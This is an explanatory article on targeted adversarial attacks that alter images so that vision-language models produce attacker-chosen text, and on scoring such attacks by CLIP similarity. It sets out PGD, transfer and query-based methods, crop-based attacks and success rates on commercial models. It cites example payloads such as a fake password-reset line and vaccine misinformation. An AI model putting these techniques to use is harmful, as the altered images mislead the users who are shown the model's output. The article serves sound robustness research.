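# Targeted attacks on vision-language models and CLIP similarity as a measure of their success

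## What is a targeted attack on a model that describes images?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image, usually with a text prompt, and answers in text. For example, it can caption a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Researchers also call these models large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs). A targeted attack on a VLM is a small change to the image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model return a description or response chosen by the attacker. The model under attack is called the victim model.

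### From pixels to words

Most current VLMs share a design that *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book (Vo, 2026), divides into a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in modern language models, then adjusts each patch's numbers using those of all the other patches. The resulting "visual tokens" contain local detail and some information about the whole scene.

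A connector, usually a small network, converts these visual tokens into the language model's format. Developers typically start from a pretrained vision encoder and train a new connector for each language model, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). In the open model Qwen3-VL, a two-layer connector also combines each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The visual tokens then sit in the language model's context like text tokens, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for the earlier Qwen2.5-VL.

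From there the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response y, given image x and prompt c, is a product over its tokens:

p(y | x, c) = p(y₁ | x, c) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, c) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, c) × …

A changed pixel can therefore affect a word late in the description both through the visual tokens and through the earlier words it has altered.

The origin of a VLM's vision encoder is often known. LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open VLM, connects a publicly available CLIP encoder directly to a language model (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). The encoder of Qwen2.5-VL began with CLIP-style training. An attacker without access to a VLM may therefore still be able to experiment on a closely related vision encoder.

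### CLIP, embeddings and cosine similarity

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is fixed and the same for both encoders. They are trained so that the embeddings of a picture and its caption are close together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They collected the pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query.

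Each step of CLIP's training used a batch of N image-text pairs and computed the similarity of every image to every text. This gave N × N similarities, N for true pairs and N² − N for mismatches. The objective raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatches, so that each image is most similar to its own text and each text to its own image. The batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones.

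The team first tried to train the model to predict the words of each caption from its image. The model learned this slowly, because almost any text can accompany a web image, so they switched to the easier task of picking out which whole text belonged with the image. The final objective rewards attention to exact wording only where it helps to tell one pair from another. Training never compares two texts directly; two sentences end up close together because they suit similar images.

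CLIP is also a family of models. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions, such as RN50 and ViT-B/32, each with its own embedding space. The text encoder in every version accepts at most 76 tokens.

The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers when one draws them as arrows from a common origin:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), then a · b = 12 + 12 = 24, both arrows have length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. The arrow (6, 8) is twice as long as a but points the same way, so its cosine with a is 1. The arrow (4, −3) is at a right angle to a, so the cosine is 0, and (−3, −4) points the opposite way, so the cosine is −1. CLIP embeddings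 have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. CLIP's code first scales every embedding to length 1, so the cosine is just a · b, and many papers write it that way.

### Small changes and the budget ε

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern of changes that someone adds to a clean image in order to change a model's output. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most any pixel value may change. If x is the clean image and x_adv the altered one, the usual notation is

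‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where the symbol ‖·‖∞ picks out the largest single change. Digital images store the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, an intensity of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, a shift of about 3% of the full range. That is very little, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values and the attacker can set each one separately.

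*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which set the pattern for much of the later work, uses a default budget of ε = 8. Zhao and colleagues also tried budgets from 2 to 64 on a VLM called UniDiffuser. As the budget increased, the effect on the response levelled off, but the damage to the picture kept growing. In the example on their conference slides, LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance from the clean image, was 0.013 at ε = 2, 0.054 at ε = 8 and 0.158 at ε = 64.

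A defence can seem to work at a small budget but fail at a larger one. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates near 100% for targeted captions on LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder. An encoder hardened against attack gave partial protection at smaller budgets, but most attacks succeeded again at ε = 8. The paper's own defences were more robust.

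Many papers scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so they write a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale as 8/255. Some older work penalizes the overall size of the perturbation without capping the change to each pixel, so its distortion figures cannot be converted to an ε.

### What the attacker knows, wants and can do

A threat model states what one assumes about the attacker. Zhao and colleagues describe it along three axes: knowledge, goals and capabilities.

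With white-box access, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change with each pixel. Black-box access means anything less, perhaps only the text that a commercial service returns. In a transfer attack, a black-box attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose gradients are available, then tries the image on the victim.

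The attacker's goal can be untargeted, where any wrong caption or answer will do, or targeted, where the response has to match a text fixed in advance. The attacker's capabilities cover what they may alter and by how much, with ε limiting the size of the change. Zhao and colleagues chose a demanding combination of black-box access, a targeted goal, ε = 8 and no control over the text prompt. In their main comparison that prompt was always "what is the content of this image?", so the figures apply to an attacker who knows which question the user will ask.

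Attacks also differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user attacks a model to get forbidden output. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, consider a third party who publishes altered images that honest users then show to their own assistants. These users must not notice anything odd, so the paper uses small perturbation budgets of 1 and 4.

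The targeted goal can now take a compact form. Write p(x; c) for the victim's response to image x and prompt c, t for the target text, and M for some measure of how well two texts match. The attacker looks for an image x_adv such that

‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε  and  M(p(x_adv; c), t) ≥ τ

where τ is the score that counts as a match. (Some papers set no τ and report the average of M.) Choosing a number for ε settles the first condition. The second has no content until somebody names M, and the definition in Zhao and colleagues leaves this to a parenthesis: "measured via text-matching metrics".

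In the first example in that paper, the clean image shows an armchair in the shape of an avocado, and the target text is "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911". Given the altered image, the VLM BLIP-2 returned "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown". An exact comparison would count the attack as a failure, and so would a search for the word "Porsche". Someone comparing the general sense of the two sentences would probably count it as a success, even though the output omits the car's make and model. Because the result depends on the test, two papers that both report an "attack success rate" (ASR) may be reporting different quantities, even with identical victims and budgets.

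### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

Untargeted attacks are much easier than targeted ones. Schlarmann and Hein measured the difference on OpenFlamingo, an open VLM with a CLIP vision encoder, using white-box access and ε = 1. For the untargeted attack, they tracked CIDEr, which scores word overlap with human captions. The unattacked model scores about 84, and human captions shuffled at random among the images score about 3. For the targeted attack, they counted how often the output contained the full target caption.

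| Optimisation steps | Untargeted: CIDEr of the captions | Targeted: success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

After 100 steps, the captions were already almost useless as descriptions, but the attacker could control what they said in only 12 of 100 cases. Poor captions are therefore weak evidence that an attacker can choose what the model says.

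It is hard to define a "wrong" caption, because a caption can differ from the original and still be true. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) found in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* that their untargeted attacks produced ungrammatical strings. They reasoned that meaningless word sequences surround every meaningful caption, so it "makes no sense" to count how many captions such an attack changes.

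### Three kinds of target

Papers often use the word "target" for three different things.

One kind of target is a meaning, given as text. Zhao and colleagues drew their target texts at random from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human captions. A good paraphrase of such a target should count as a success, so the measure has to detect paraphrases.

The target can also be the content of an image. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) defines the task without a target sentence. The attack alters an image, within the budget, to bring it as close as possible to the target image in the embedding space of surrogate models. The paper's method, M-Attack-V2, had a success rate of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, up from 40% for its predecessor, and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, up from 85%. But a picture of a dog on a beach has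 many true descriptions, some of which leave out the beach, so someone has to decide what a response must mention before it can be scored, and that decision becomes part of the measure.

The target can also be an exact string. Schlarmann and Hein used "Please reset your password" and counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the sentence word for word. With 500 steps and no example images in the prompt, the attack succeeded in 51.66% of cases at ε = 1 and in all cases at ε = 4. For a longer sentence, a false report of severe side effects after vaccination, it succeeded in 4% of cases at ε = 1 and 83.8% at ε = 4. Such a string need not describe any picture, and a near miss may be useless to the attacker, since a web address with one wrong letter, for example, leads somewhere else.

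An attack that produces an exact target string also produces its meaning, but an attack can produce the meaning without the exact string. These kinds of target are confused partly because a single attack can involve more than one. In the 2023 paper, Zhao and colleagues start with a sentence, use the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw it, alter the clean image to bring it closer to the drawing in embedding space, and compare the victim model's response with the original sentence. Details missing from the drawing can't influence how the image is altered at the embedding stage. If the drawing shows a sports car that only an enthusiast would recognise as a 911, "sports car" is about the most specific description we can expect from the victim model.

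### Attacks on captioners before 2023

In earlier, simpler image captioners, a convolutional neural network (CNN) condensed the image into features, and a recurrent neural network (RNN) wrote a caption from them word by word. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) published Show-and-Fool, one of the earliest attacks on such systems. They had white-box access to a captioner named Show-and-Tell and altered 1,000 MS-COCO images.

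The attack had two possible goals. The first was to make the model produce an exact target caption. The targets were captions that the model had produced for other photographs, because no attack can make a captioner write a passive sentence, for example, if its training data contained none. This succeeded for 95.8% of images. The second goal was to make the caption include every keyword in a set, in any order. This succeeded for 97.1% of images with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the model captioned a photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

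Attacks on image classifiers were already routine in 2017, and Chen and colleagues tested whether they would also work on a captioner. They took two standard methods, which changed the CNN's own class label to the chosen one every time, and fed the altered images to the full captioner. They counted an attack as successful if the caption contained any word from the target label or its broader categories, such as "food" for "broccoli". Even by this lenient test, the success rates were only 22.4% and 34.5%, so complete control over the label gave an attacker little control over the caption.

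The paper also tested its altered images on a second captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell. Two captioners word the same photograph differently, so it replaced the exact test with similarity scores such as METEOR, which compares words and allows for synonyms. On clean images, the two models' captions scored 0.300 against each other. With the strongest perturbations, the second model's captions scored 0.232 against the target and 0.110 against its own original captions. A score of 0.232 is low on a scale that ends at 1 but rather good compared with 0.300, and the paper concluded that most of the shortfall came from the mismatch between the models.

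Xu and colleagues required particular words at particular positions in the caption. For complete captions, their best method produced 4,963 of 5,000 targets on Show-Attend-and-Tell, or 99.26%. Leaving three words free lowered the rate to 56%, because the free words made the later positions harder to predict. On Show-and-Tell, the same method's success rate for complete captions was 44%. They also reran Show-and-Fool on that captioner and got 52% or 66%, depending on the variant, whereas Chen and colleagues, who invented the method, had reported 95.8%. Both papers required an identical caption, so the success test cannot explain the gap. A likelier cause is that Chen and colleagues searched for the best trade-off between success and distortion for each image, while the rerun kept it fixed. The two experiments also used different targets.

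The case against exact matching came from Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack used only the captioner's CNN and aimed at the features of a target image, with no target caption at all. Since one picture can have several correct captions, they considered exact match an inappropriate criterion and also counted a success whenever the METEOR score between the new caption and the target image's caption passed a threshold. These are their results on Show-and-Tell, with ε as a scaling factor for images whose values run from −1 to 1:

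| Success test | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR above 0.15 | 71.3% | 79.2% | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| METEOR above 0.20 | 64.1% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 81.9% |
| METEOR above 0.25 | 50.4% | 62.4% | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Identical caption | 31.9% | 47.7% | 55.6% | 64.1% |

For the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", the caption "a black and white dog sitting in a kitchen" passed the strictest of the three METEOR tests even though it doesn't mention a bottle. The caption "A dog looking around with open mouth" failed all three, although it also describes a dog. The success rate was 64.1% both for the weakest perturbation under the middle threshold and for the strongest perturbation under exact match. Relaxing the test therefore had the same effect on the success rate as making the perturbation six times as strong.

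## How is an image altered so that the model describes something else?

An attacker adjusts an image's pixels to try to make the victim model's response match the target text. Without the victim's gradients, the attacker has to increase some other quantity and hope that this also brings the response closer to the target. Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed three such quantities, and most later attacks build on one of them. The example throughout is the avocado armchair, with the sentence about a sketched Porsche as the target text t.

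### Three quantities to maximise

Write f for the surrogate's image encoder and g for its text encoder, with every embedding scaled to length 1, so that a product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. The most direct objective matches the altered image to the target text:

maximise f(x_adv) · g(t), subject to ‖x_adv − x‖∞ ≤ ε

CLIP is trained to place images close to their captions, so an image whose embedding is close to that of the Porsche sentence should pass for a picture of a Porsche. This works on the surrogate itself. With CLIP ViT-B/32, unrelated clean images had an average similarity of 0.142 to the target text, pictures generated from that text had 0.313, and the altered images reached 0.570. However, the altered images transferred to other models less well than images made with the next objective, and Zhao and colleagues suspected overfitting to the surrogate.

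The alternative is to match the altered image to another image. A text-to-image generator h, such as Stable Diffusion, first draws the target text, and the attacker then solves

maximise f(x_adv) · f(h(t)), subject to the same limit

The paper adds this step because models like CLIP can treat a caption as a "bag of words", largely ignoring how the words fit together. The text embedding may then represent the scene poorly. A drawing of the Porsche also gives the attack a target that at least one image already meets. Images altered in this way had a similarity of 0.302 to the target text, just below the 0.313 of the generated pictures. The attacker needs only the generator's output, so a commercial image service would be enough. Real photographs worked about as well as generated pictures, but a generator lets the attacker choose any sentence as the target.

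Neither formula contains the victim model or the user's question, because all the work happens on the surrogate. The remaining objective does include them:

maximise g(p(x_adv; c)) · g(t), subject to the same limit

This quantity, the target similarity, is the cosine similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of the victim's response p(x_adv; c) and the target text. It is the closest of the three to what the attacker wants, and the paper also uses it to score the finished attack. But the attacker has to query the victim repeatedly and choose a prompt in advance.

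### Following the gradient

For the two objectives that involve only the surrogate, the attacker can compute the gradient exactly. It gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the similarity s would change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this in a loop. If Δ is the current perturbation, x_adv − x, one step is

Δ ← clip(Δ + α · sign(∇s), −ε, ε)

where α is the step size and "clip" pulls any value outside the budget back to its edge. That last operation is the projection. (The word "descent" comes from problems where one reduces an error; here the attacker climbs.) A further clip keeps the finished pixel values between 0 and 255.

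Suppose one green value in the back of the armchair is 120, and raising it would bring the chair's embedding closer to that of the Porsche drawing. With α = 1, the value becomes 121 after one step. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value reaches 128 after eight steps and stays there, because ε = 8. If the sign flips, the value moves back down. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so a pixel with a tiny influence moves as far as an important one. This doesn't hold back the attack, because ε limits each pixel value separately, and changing one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

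Starting with no perturbation, Zhao and colleagues ran 100 such steps per image, which took about 0.6 seconds on ViT-B/32. At the end, a person would still see an avocado armchair, but the surrogate's embedding of the image would be close to that of a sketched sports car.

### Estimating a gradient from responses

The attacker can't differentiate through a victim that returns only text, but can estimate the gradient by trial and error. Let F(x) be the target similarity of the victim's response to image x. The random gradient-free method used by Zhao and colleagues adds N random noise patterns δ₁, …, δ_N to the image, each scaled by σ, and computes

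∇F(x) ≈ (1/(Nσ)) × Σ [F(x + σδₙ) − F(x)] δₙ

Each term in the estimate is a noise pattern weighted by how much it changes the target similarity. For example, if the victim's current response has a target similarity of 0.50, one pattern might raise it to 0.53 and another lower it to 0.48. Their weights would be 0.03 and −0.02, so the estimate points towards the first pattern and away from the second. The attacker then takes a PGD step with the estimated gradient. The team used 100 noisy queries per step and eight steps, or about 800 queries per image.

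The estimate becomes exact only as σ shrinks to zero and N grows without limit. Neither is practical. The victim's output is text, and a pattern too faint to change any word has a weight of zero. The experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 8, as large as the whole perturbation budget, and only 100 random patterns for an image with more than 150,000 values. Because the resulting estimate is rough, the full attack starts with the image-matching objective and then uses queries to refine the result, all within the same ε. In tests on UniDiffuser with a fixed budget, a mix of the two stages worked better than either alone. For the armchair, the combined attack made BLIP-2 produce the caption about a pencil drawing of a sports car.

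### Why the alteration can affect another model

The image-matching stage changes the armchair's embedding in the surrogate, but the victim is a different model. The simplest explanation for transfer is that the two models share a vision encoder. Many VLMs use a CLIP encoder, and Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, note that such models inherit the encoder's vulnerability. If the encoder's features suggest a car, the language model cannot correct them because it has no other access to the image.

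To explain why attacks transfer between unrelated encoders, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that models trained on different data and by different methods still have to identify the main objects in an image. A perturbation that carries features of a car, rather than just exploiting a quirk of one network, should therefore affect many models. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that using several surrogates at once greatly improves transfer.

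Extra reasoning offers limited protection because it relies on the same visual features. Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 2023 paper, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 images altered with their M-Attack-V2 method. In one case, o3 marked the central area as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer was still close in meaning to the target image.

### Why it can fail

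Zhao and colleagues (2023) cautioned that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and victim are. The 2026 team measured this between vision encoders. They altered 1,000 images using one surrogate at a time and scored how well the match with the target carried over to other encoders. These are some of the scores with CLIP ViT-B/32 as the surrogate:

| Encoder tested | Patch size (pixels) | Transfer score |
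|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 16 | 0.55 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on the LAION data set | 32 | 0.49 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 14 | 0.37 |
| DINOv2-Large | 14 | 0.09 |

The paper concludes that transfer is hardest between encoders with different patch sizes. These scores suggest that training matters at least as much as patch size. CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2-Large use the same patch size, but DINOv2 learned from images without captions, and its score is a quarter as high.

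A perturbation can also lose its effect if the image changes before it reaches the victim model. Zhao and colleagues (2023) saved their images in the PNG format, which preserves every pixel value, and then tested the effect of random noise. One altered painting of sunflowers made the model answer "A red and black bird sitting on top of a tree branch". With a little noise added, the model described the bird as sitting on a sunflower, and with more noise it described three sunflowers in a field. JPEG compression also weakened several later attacks, as did DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model.

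Some attacks fail because they stop too early. In the failures that the 2023 paper shows, the model's response is partway between a description of the clean image and the target text. More PGD steps could fix this without a larger ε.

### Random crops and several surrogates

Li and colleagues began by examining failed attacks on commercial models. The perturbations from earlier methods were spread almost uniformly over their allowed range and had no recognisable structure. Depending on the attack and the model, 6% to 76% of the responses to failed attacks were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". These responses reflected the alteration to the image but did not mention the intended object, such as a car.

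The 2023 paper had reported something similar for its successful attacks, where neither people nor a captioning model could find the target in the perturbation alone. It presented this as a sign of how vulnerable VLMs are, while Li and colleagues took the missing structure as the reason for poor transfer.

Their method, M-Attack, never matches the whole altered image at once. At each step it cuts out a random region, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding towards that of the target image, or of a region of it. With several surrogate encoders f₁, …, f_m, the objective is

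maximise the average over j of cos(f_j(crop of x_adv), f_j(crop of x_tgt))

where x_tgt is the target image. For the armchair, one step might use the chair's upper left and the next an overlapping region further down. A perturbation that suggests a car only when the encoder has the entire picture no longer scores well, because each large region has to suggest one by itself. The overlap keeps the regions consistent with one another, and the parts that don't overlap add new detail. The middle of the picture falls within most of the crops, so features of the target build up there.

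Ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, support this account. Cropping the altered image was essential, while cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the altered image, which also changes the visible region, worked fairly well, but varying its colours did not. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer.

Averaging over surrogates is another way to reduce overfitting, because a quirk of one encoder has little effect on the average. The encoders also affect the perturbation differently. In Li and colleagues' visualisations, those with small patches produced fine detail, and those with large patches preserved the overall shape.

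### Matching the parts of a picture

An image's embedding usually comes from a summary token called CLS, but a VLM's language model typically works from the patches. Jia and colleagues argue that matching only the CLS token ignores local detail and makes the perturbation specific to the surrogate model. Their method, FOA-Attack, matches both the CLS token and the patches.

Comparing patches position by position would make little sense here, since a wheel in the Porsche drawing may lie where the armchair image has only background. FOA-Attack therefore groups each image's patch features into a few clusters and looks for the cheapest way to pair the clusters of one image with those of the other. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest total cost. If C_ab is 1 minus the similarity of cluster a in the altered image and cluster b in the target, the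 method finds shares π_ab that

minimise Σ C_ab π_ab

with the shares for every cluster adding up to the same total. Take two clusters in each image, with costs of 0.2 and 0.9 for the first row and 0.8 and 0.3 for the second. Pairing them in order costs 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the crossed pairing costs 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The attack chooses the cheaper plan, then changes the pixels to lower its cost further, while also raising the similarity of the two summaries.

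FOA-Attack also adjusts the weight of each surrogate encoder during the optimisation, giving less weight to those whose error is falling fastest. With equal weights, the optimisation can make most of its progress on an encoder that is easy to fool and little on the rest.

### Averaging over crops

Random cropping makes it hard for the attack's steps to build on one another. Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients that M-Attack computes from successive crops and found that their cosine similarity was close to zero, even within the pixels that the crops shared.

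They trace this to vision transformers cutting an image into a fixed grid of patches. If the crop moves slightly, each patch contains different pixels, the patches exchange information differently, and the gradient's sharp peaks move. ResNet-50, a convolutional network without such a grid, had much steadier gradients across overlapping crops.

M-Attack-V2 computes gradients from K crops and averages them before changing the image. Think of each gradient as a direction μ that all crops share plus an error peculiar to the crop. If σ² now stands for the variance of a single gradient and ρ for the average correlation between errors, the paper shows that

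variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) ρσ²

With ten crops and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to a tenth. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, the bound on the variance is 0.19σ², and it cannot fall below 0.1σ² however many crops are used. In practice, the similarity between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2, which is a clear improvement but still weak agreement.

Cropping the target causes a different problem, because each crop changes the goal. If a crop of the Porsche drawing were mostly blank paper, that step would move the armchair image's embedding towards that of blank paper. M-Attack-V2 alters the target only mildly and adds a few auxiliary images with similar embeddings, which here might be other drawings of sports cars. The attack then aims at a small group of related pictures. M-Attack-V2 also keeps a running average of past gradients, which gives more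 weight to directions that recur over many steps.

In the successful examples, the perturbation contains clearer shapes related to the target. The victim model may be responding partly to a faint but real picture in the image, which would explain why such images transfer between quite different models. "Invisible noise" is therefore a poor description of these attacks.

### Using the encoder's intermediate layers

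A vision encoder processes an image through a stack of layers, and the attacks so far use only the output of the last. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, argue that earlier layers often hold local features that transfer better. Their PRAF-Attack has to decide which layers to use. For each candidate, it computes the gradient that would bring that layer's average patch features closer to the target's, and compares it with the gradient for the final summary:

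score of a layer = cos(gradient for the final summary, gradient for the layer)

A high score means the pixel changes that improve the match at that layer also improve the overall match. The method picks high-scoring layers that are some distance apart in the ranking, because adjacent layers tend to contain much of the same information.

Within those layers, PRAF-Attack compares patches at the same position and keeps only the most similar pairs. This is cruder than FOA-Attack's search for the best pairing, but faster. In Wang and colleagues' timings, PRAF-Attack took 109 seconds per image and FOA-Attack took 245.

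PRAF-Attack also changes the target over time. Matching a sharp target from the start can get the optimisation stuck on fine texture that affects only the surrogate. The method therefore first shrinks the target image and enlarges it again, which leaves coarse blocks, and then restores the detail in stages. The armchair image would first acquire features of the car's outline and later those of the pencil lines. When the team removed one component at a time, removing the choice of intermediate layers reduced performance the most.

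### Generating the image or the perturbation

All these attacks start from a finished photograph and push its pixels about within a budget. Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, objected that this was slow and left unnatural noise, which they thought also harmed transfer. Their method, AdvDiffVLM, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise in small steps. It adds noise to the clean image, then removes it step by step while steering the result towards the target. In simplified form, Bayes' theorem gives

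∇ log p(x | target) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(target | x)

The first term on the right is the diffusion model's usual correction, which makes the image more natural. The second term makes the image fit the target better, and AdvDiffVLM estimates it with several CLIP encoders. A mask limits how much the most important parts of the original change, so the armchair stays recognisable and the target's features spread over the rest of the picture.

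Unlike PGD, AdvDiffVLM does not limit the change to each pixel to a fixed ε, so it can't be compared exactly with the other attacks at the same perturbation budget. Whether it is faster depends on which attack it is compared with. Guo and colleagues reported that it was five to ten times faster than the leading transfer attacks at the time, but in a later test by Wang and colleagues it took 113 seconds per image, slightly more than M-Attack's 105.

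AnyAttack avoids a separate optimisation for every image. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, train a network G that takes the embedding of a target image and produces a perturbation to add to some unrelated image x_r. Training adjusts the network so that

f(x_r + G(f(x_tgt))) ≈ f(x_tgt)

Training requires no labels, because any image can serve as the target and any other as the carrier. This let the team train the network on LAION-400M, which contains about 400 million web images. The training objective resembles CLIP's in that each altered image must be closer to its own target than to any other target in the batch. The team then fine-tuned the network on smaller data sets, with additional surrogates to improve transfer.

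Once trained, the network produces a perturbation almost instantly. But its input is only the target, so it can't adapt the perturbation to the image it will be added to. The armchair image would get the same Porsche perturbation as a photograph of a cake. This may be why the results look "template-like", as Li and colleagues put it. Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten people 40 altered images from four attacks and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. The participants picked 84% of AnyAttack's images and 30% of M-Attack's.

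## Why is success scored by CLIP similarity to the target?

A VLM under attack responds in ordinary language, so researchers need a way to measure how close the response is to the target text. Since 2023 many have used target similarity, the cosine similarity between the CLIP text embeddings of the response and the target. CLIP is not an obvious tool for comparing two sentences, because OpenAI built it to match images with captions.

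### From a response to a score

Zhao and colleagues (2023) show the victim model an altered image together with a fixed prompt. They pass the response and the target text through the same CLIP text encoder, take the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and average the cosines over all the test images. With n images,

target similarity = (1/n) × Σ g(p(x_adv,i; c)) · g(tᵢ)

where x_adv,i is the i-th altered image, tᵢ is its target text, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before.

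The team then repeats the calculation with five versions of CLIP. For the victim model BLIP-2 under the strongest attack, the scores were 0.656 with RN50, 0.633 with RN101, 0.665 with ViT-B/16, 0.681 with ViT-B/32 and 0.555 with ViT-L/14, an average of 0.638. Each version has its own embedding space, so only the cosine similarities can be averaged, not the embeddings. The scores differ only because of the encoders, since the responses and targets are the same in all five cases.

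Using several encoders also gives some protection against overfitting, because this attack's query stage is designed to increase the same CLIP similarity that is later used as the score. The protection is limited because all five encoders were trained on the same data.

The calculation uses no image, which is an advantage because the attacker computed the perturbation to mislead image encoders like CLIP's. If CLIP compared responses with the altered image of an avocado armchair, it might score one about a sports car as a close match.

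### Other numbers called "CLIP score"

Papers often call target similarity the "CLIP score", but they use the same name for several other quantities:

| What CLIP compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| Victim's response and target text | The response resembles the target |
| Altered image and target text | The encoder matches the image to the target |
| Altered image and target image | The encoder sees the two images as similar |
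| Image and victim's caption | The caption fits the image |

Zhao and colleagues use "CLIP score" both for the similarity between a victim model's response and the target text and for the similarity between the adversarial image and the target text. The image-text score shows whether the attack worked on the surrogate, before any victim model has responded. The two scores have very different scales. With ViT-B/32, even images generated from a target text had an average similarity of only 0.313 to that text. BLIP-2's responses to unaltered images scored 0.503 against randomly chosen target texts. A score of 0.4 would therefore be high for an image and a text but low for two texts.

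Guo and colleagues call the third quantity CLIP_img. They use it to track how close their altered images are to the target images, and they define the attacker's actual goal separately, as the similarity between two texts.

In untargeted attacks, a lower CLIP similarity can mean a stronger attack. *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) compares images with the captions that victim models give them. A drop in similarity shows that the captions no longer fit the images, but not that they have moved closer to any particular text.

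Some papers also measure how far an attack moves an image from its original position in the embedding space. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured this distance with ViT-L/14 and found a correlation of only 0.118 with the attack's similarity score on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the distance was a poor predictor of whether the victim gave the desired response.

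### Why not count matching words?

An attack on an image classifier is easy to score because the classifier returns one label from a fixed list. A VLM's output is harder to score because it can describe a sports car in countless ways. For the target "a hand drawn sketch of a Porsche 911", a useful measure should give BLIP-2's response "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown" a much higher score than its caption for the unaltered image, "a stuffed chair in the shape of an avocado".

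Exact matching gives both responses zero. So does BLEU-4, a measure from machine translation. It finds what share of the response's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in a reference text, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the response is shorter than the reference. The last response in this table is invented for comparison:

| Response | Words shared with target | Two-word sequences shared | BLEU-4 |
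|---|---|---|---|
| "a stuffed chair in the shape of an avocado" | 2 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| "a pencil drawing of sports car is shown" | 2 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| "a hand drawn sketch of a bicycle" | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 0.70 |

The real responses share only the words "a" and "of" with the target, so BLEU-4 doesn't distinguish the successful attack from no attack at all. The bicycle description gets a high score because it happens to use the target's phrasing.

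CIDEr, the usual measure for image captions, gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the data set. This reduces the influence of "a" and "of", but the rarest words in the target are probably "Porsche" and "911", which the response lacks. CIDEr is also sensitive to the choice between near-synonyms. In an example from *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021), the caption "A red fire hydrant spewing water on a street" scored 139.2 and the same caption with "spraying" scored 205.2, although human raters gave them identical marks.

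Some earlier attack papers used METEOR, which counts synonyms as matches. But "sports car" is a broader term than "Porsche 911", not a synonym for it. CLIP's text encoder is more likely to place the two sentences close together, because both could accompany similar pictures on the web.

### Cost and convenience

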